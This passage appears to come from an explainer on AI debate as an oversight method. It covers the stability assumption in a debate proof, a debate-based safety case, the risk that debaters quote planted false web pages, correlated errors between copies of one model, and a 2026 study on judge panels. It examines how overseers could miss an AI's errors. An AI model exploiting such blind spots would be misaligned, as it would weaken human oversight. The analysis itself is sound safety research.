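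4. They continue with that claim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can check.

In the example of the enormous number, Bob gives each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor, and points out that the halves can't both be free of factors. Alice has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. She can't find the factor either, so she can only guess. An honest Bob can therefore defend his position with about as much computing power as Alice, which the earlier rules didn't guarantee.

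The proof assumes *stability*, roughly that small changes in the estimates for the smaller claims barely change the main conclusion. Long chains of reasoning can easily violate this assumption. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.99% likely to be sound, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being sound. If each step is 99.9% likely to be sound, that chance falls to about 37%. Bob would have to tell these two cases apart, and a judge could hardly check whether he had. The protocol therefore works for true claims with a stable argument, but may fail to establish those with only a fragile one.

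The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and training real models to follow these rules is a separate problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. It assumes, among other things, that the stakes are low enough for the developer to tolerate a few mistakes and correct them through further training. This assumption may be reasonable for a research assistant whose errors do limited damage, but not for a system that could do irreversible harm with one action.

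### What the judge still takes on trust

A verified quote shows that a document contains certain words. That was enough in the story experiments, because whatever the story said was true. In the abscess debate, the judge also has to trust the guideline. Alice can attack it as outdated and Bob can cite a newer one, and they then argue about which medical society is more reliable. If someone has written web pages for AI systems to find, both debaters may accurately quote false statements.

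The judge also relies on each debater to notice the other's mistakes. Suppose Alice is wrong 20% of the time, and Bob spots 80% of her mistakes and never objects to a correct answer. When Bob has no objection, the chance that Alice is wrong is about 5%. If Bob shares the misconceptions behind half of Alice's mistakes and spots 80% of the rest, that chance is about 13%. In both cases, the judge sees only that Bob agrees. Using copies of one model makes the debaters equally skilled but also makes shared misconceptions more likely.

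Adding judges has the same weakness if they are too alike. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, and their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, though these judges also had different personas. People did best without discussion. When the researchers combined people's separate verdicts, giving more weight to the more confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

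Someone also has to decide who is fit to judge. Irving and colleagues suggested testing people for belief bias and giving better judges more weight. In the story experiments, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, compared with an average of 84%. The researchers could identify these judges only because the stories came with an answer key. To find such judges for questions about surgery, a developer would first need surgeons to provide an answer key.
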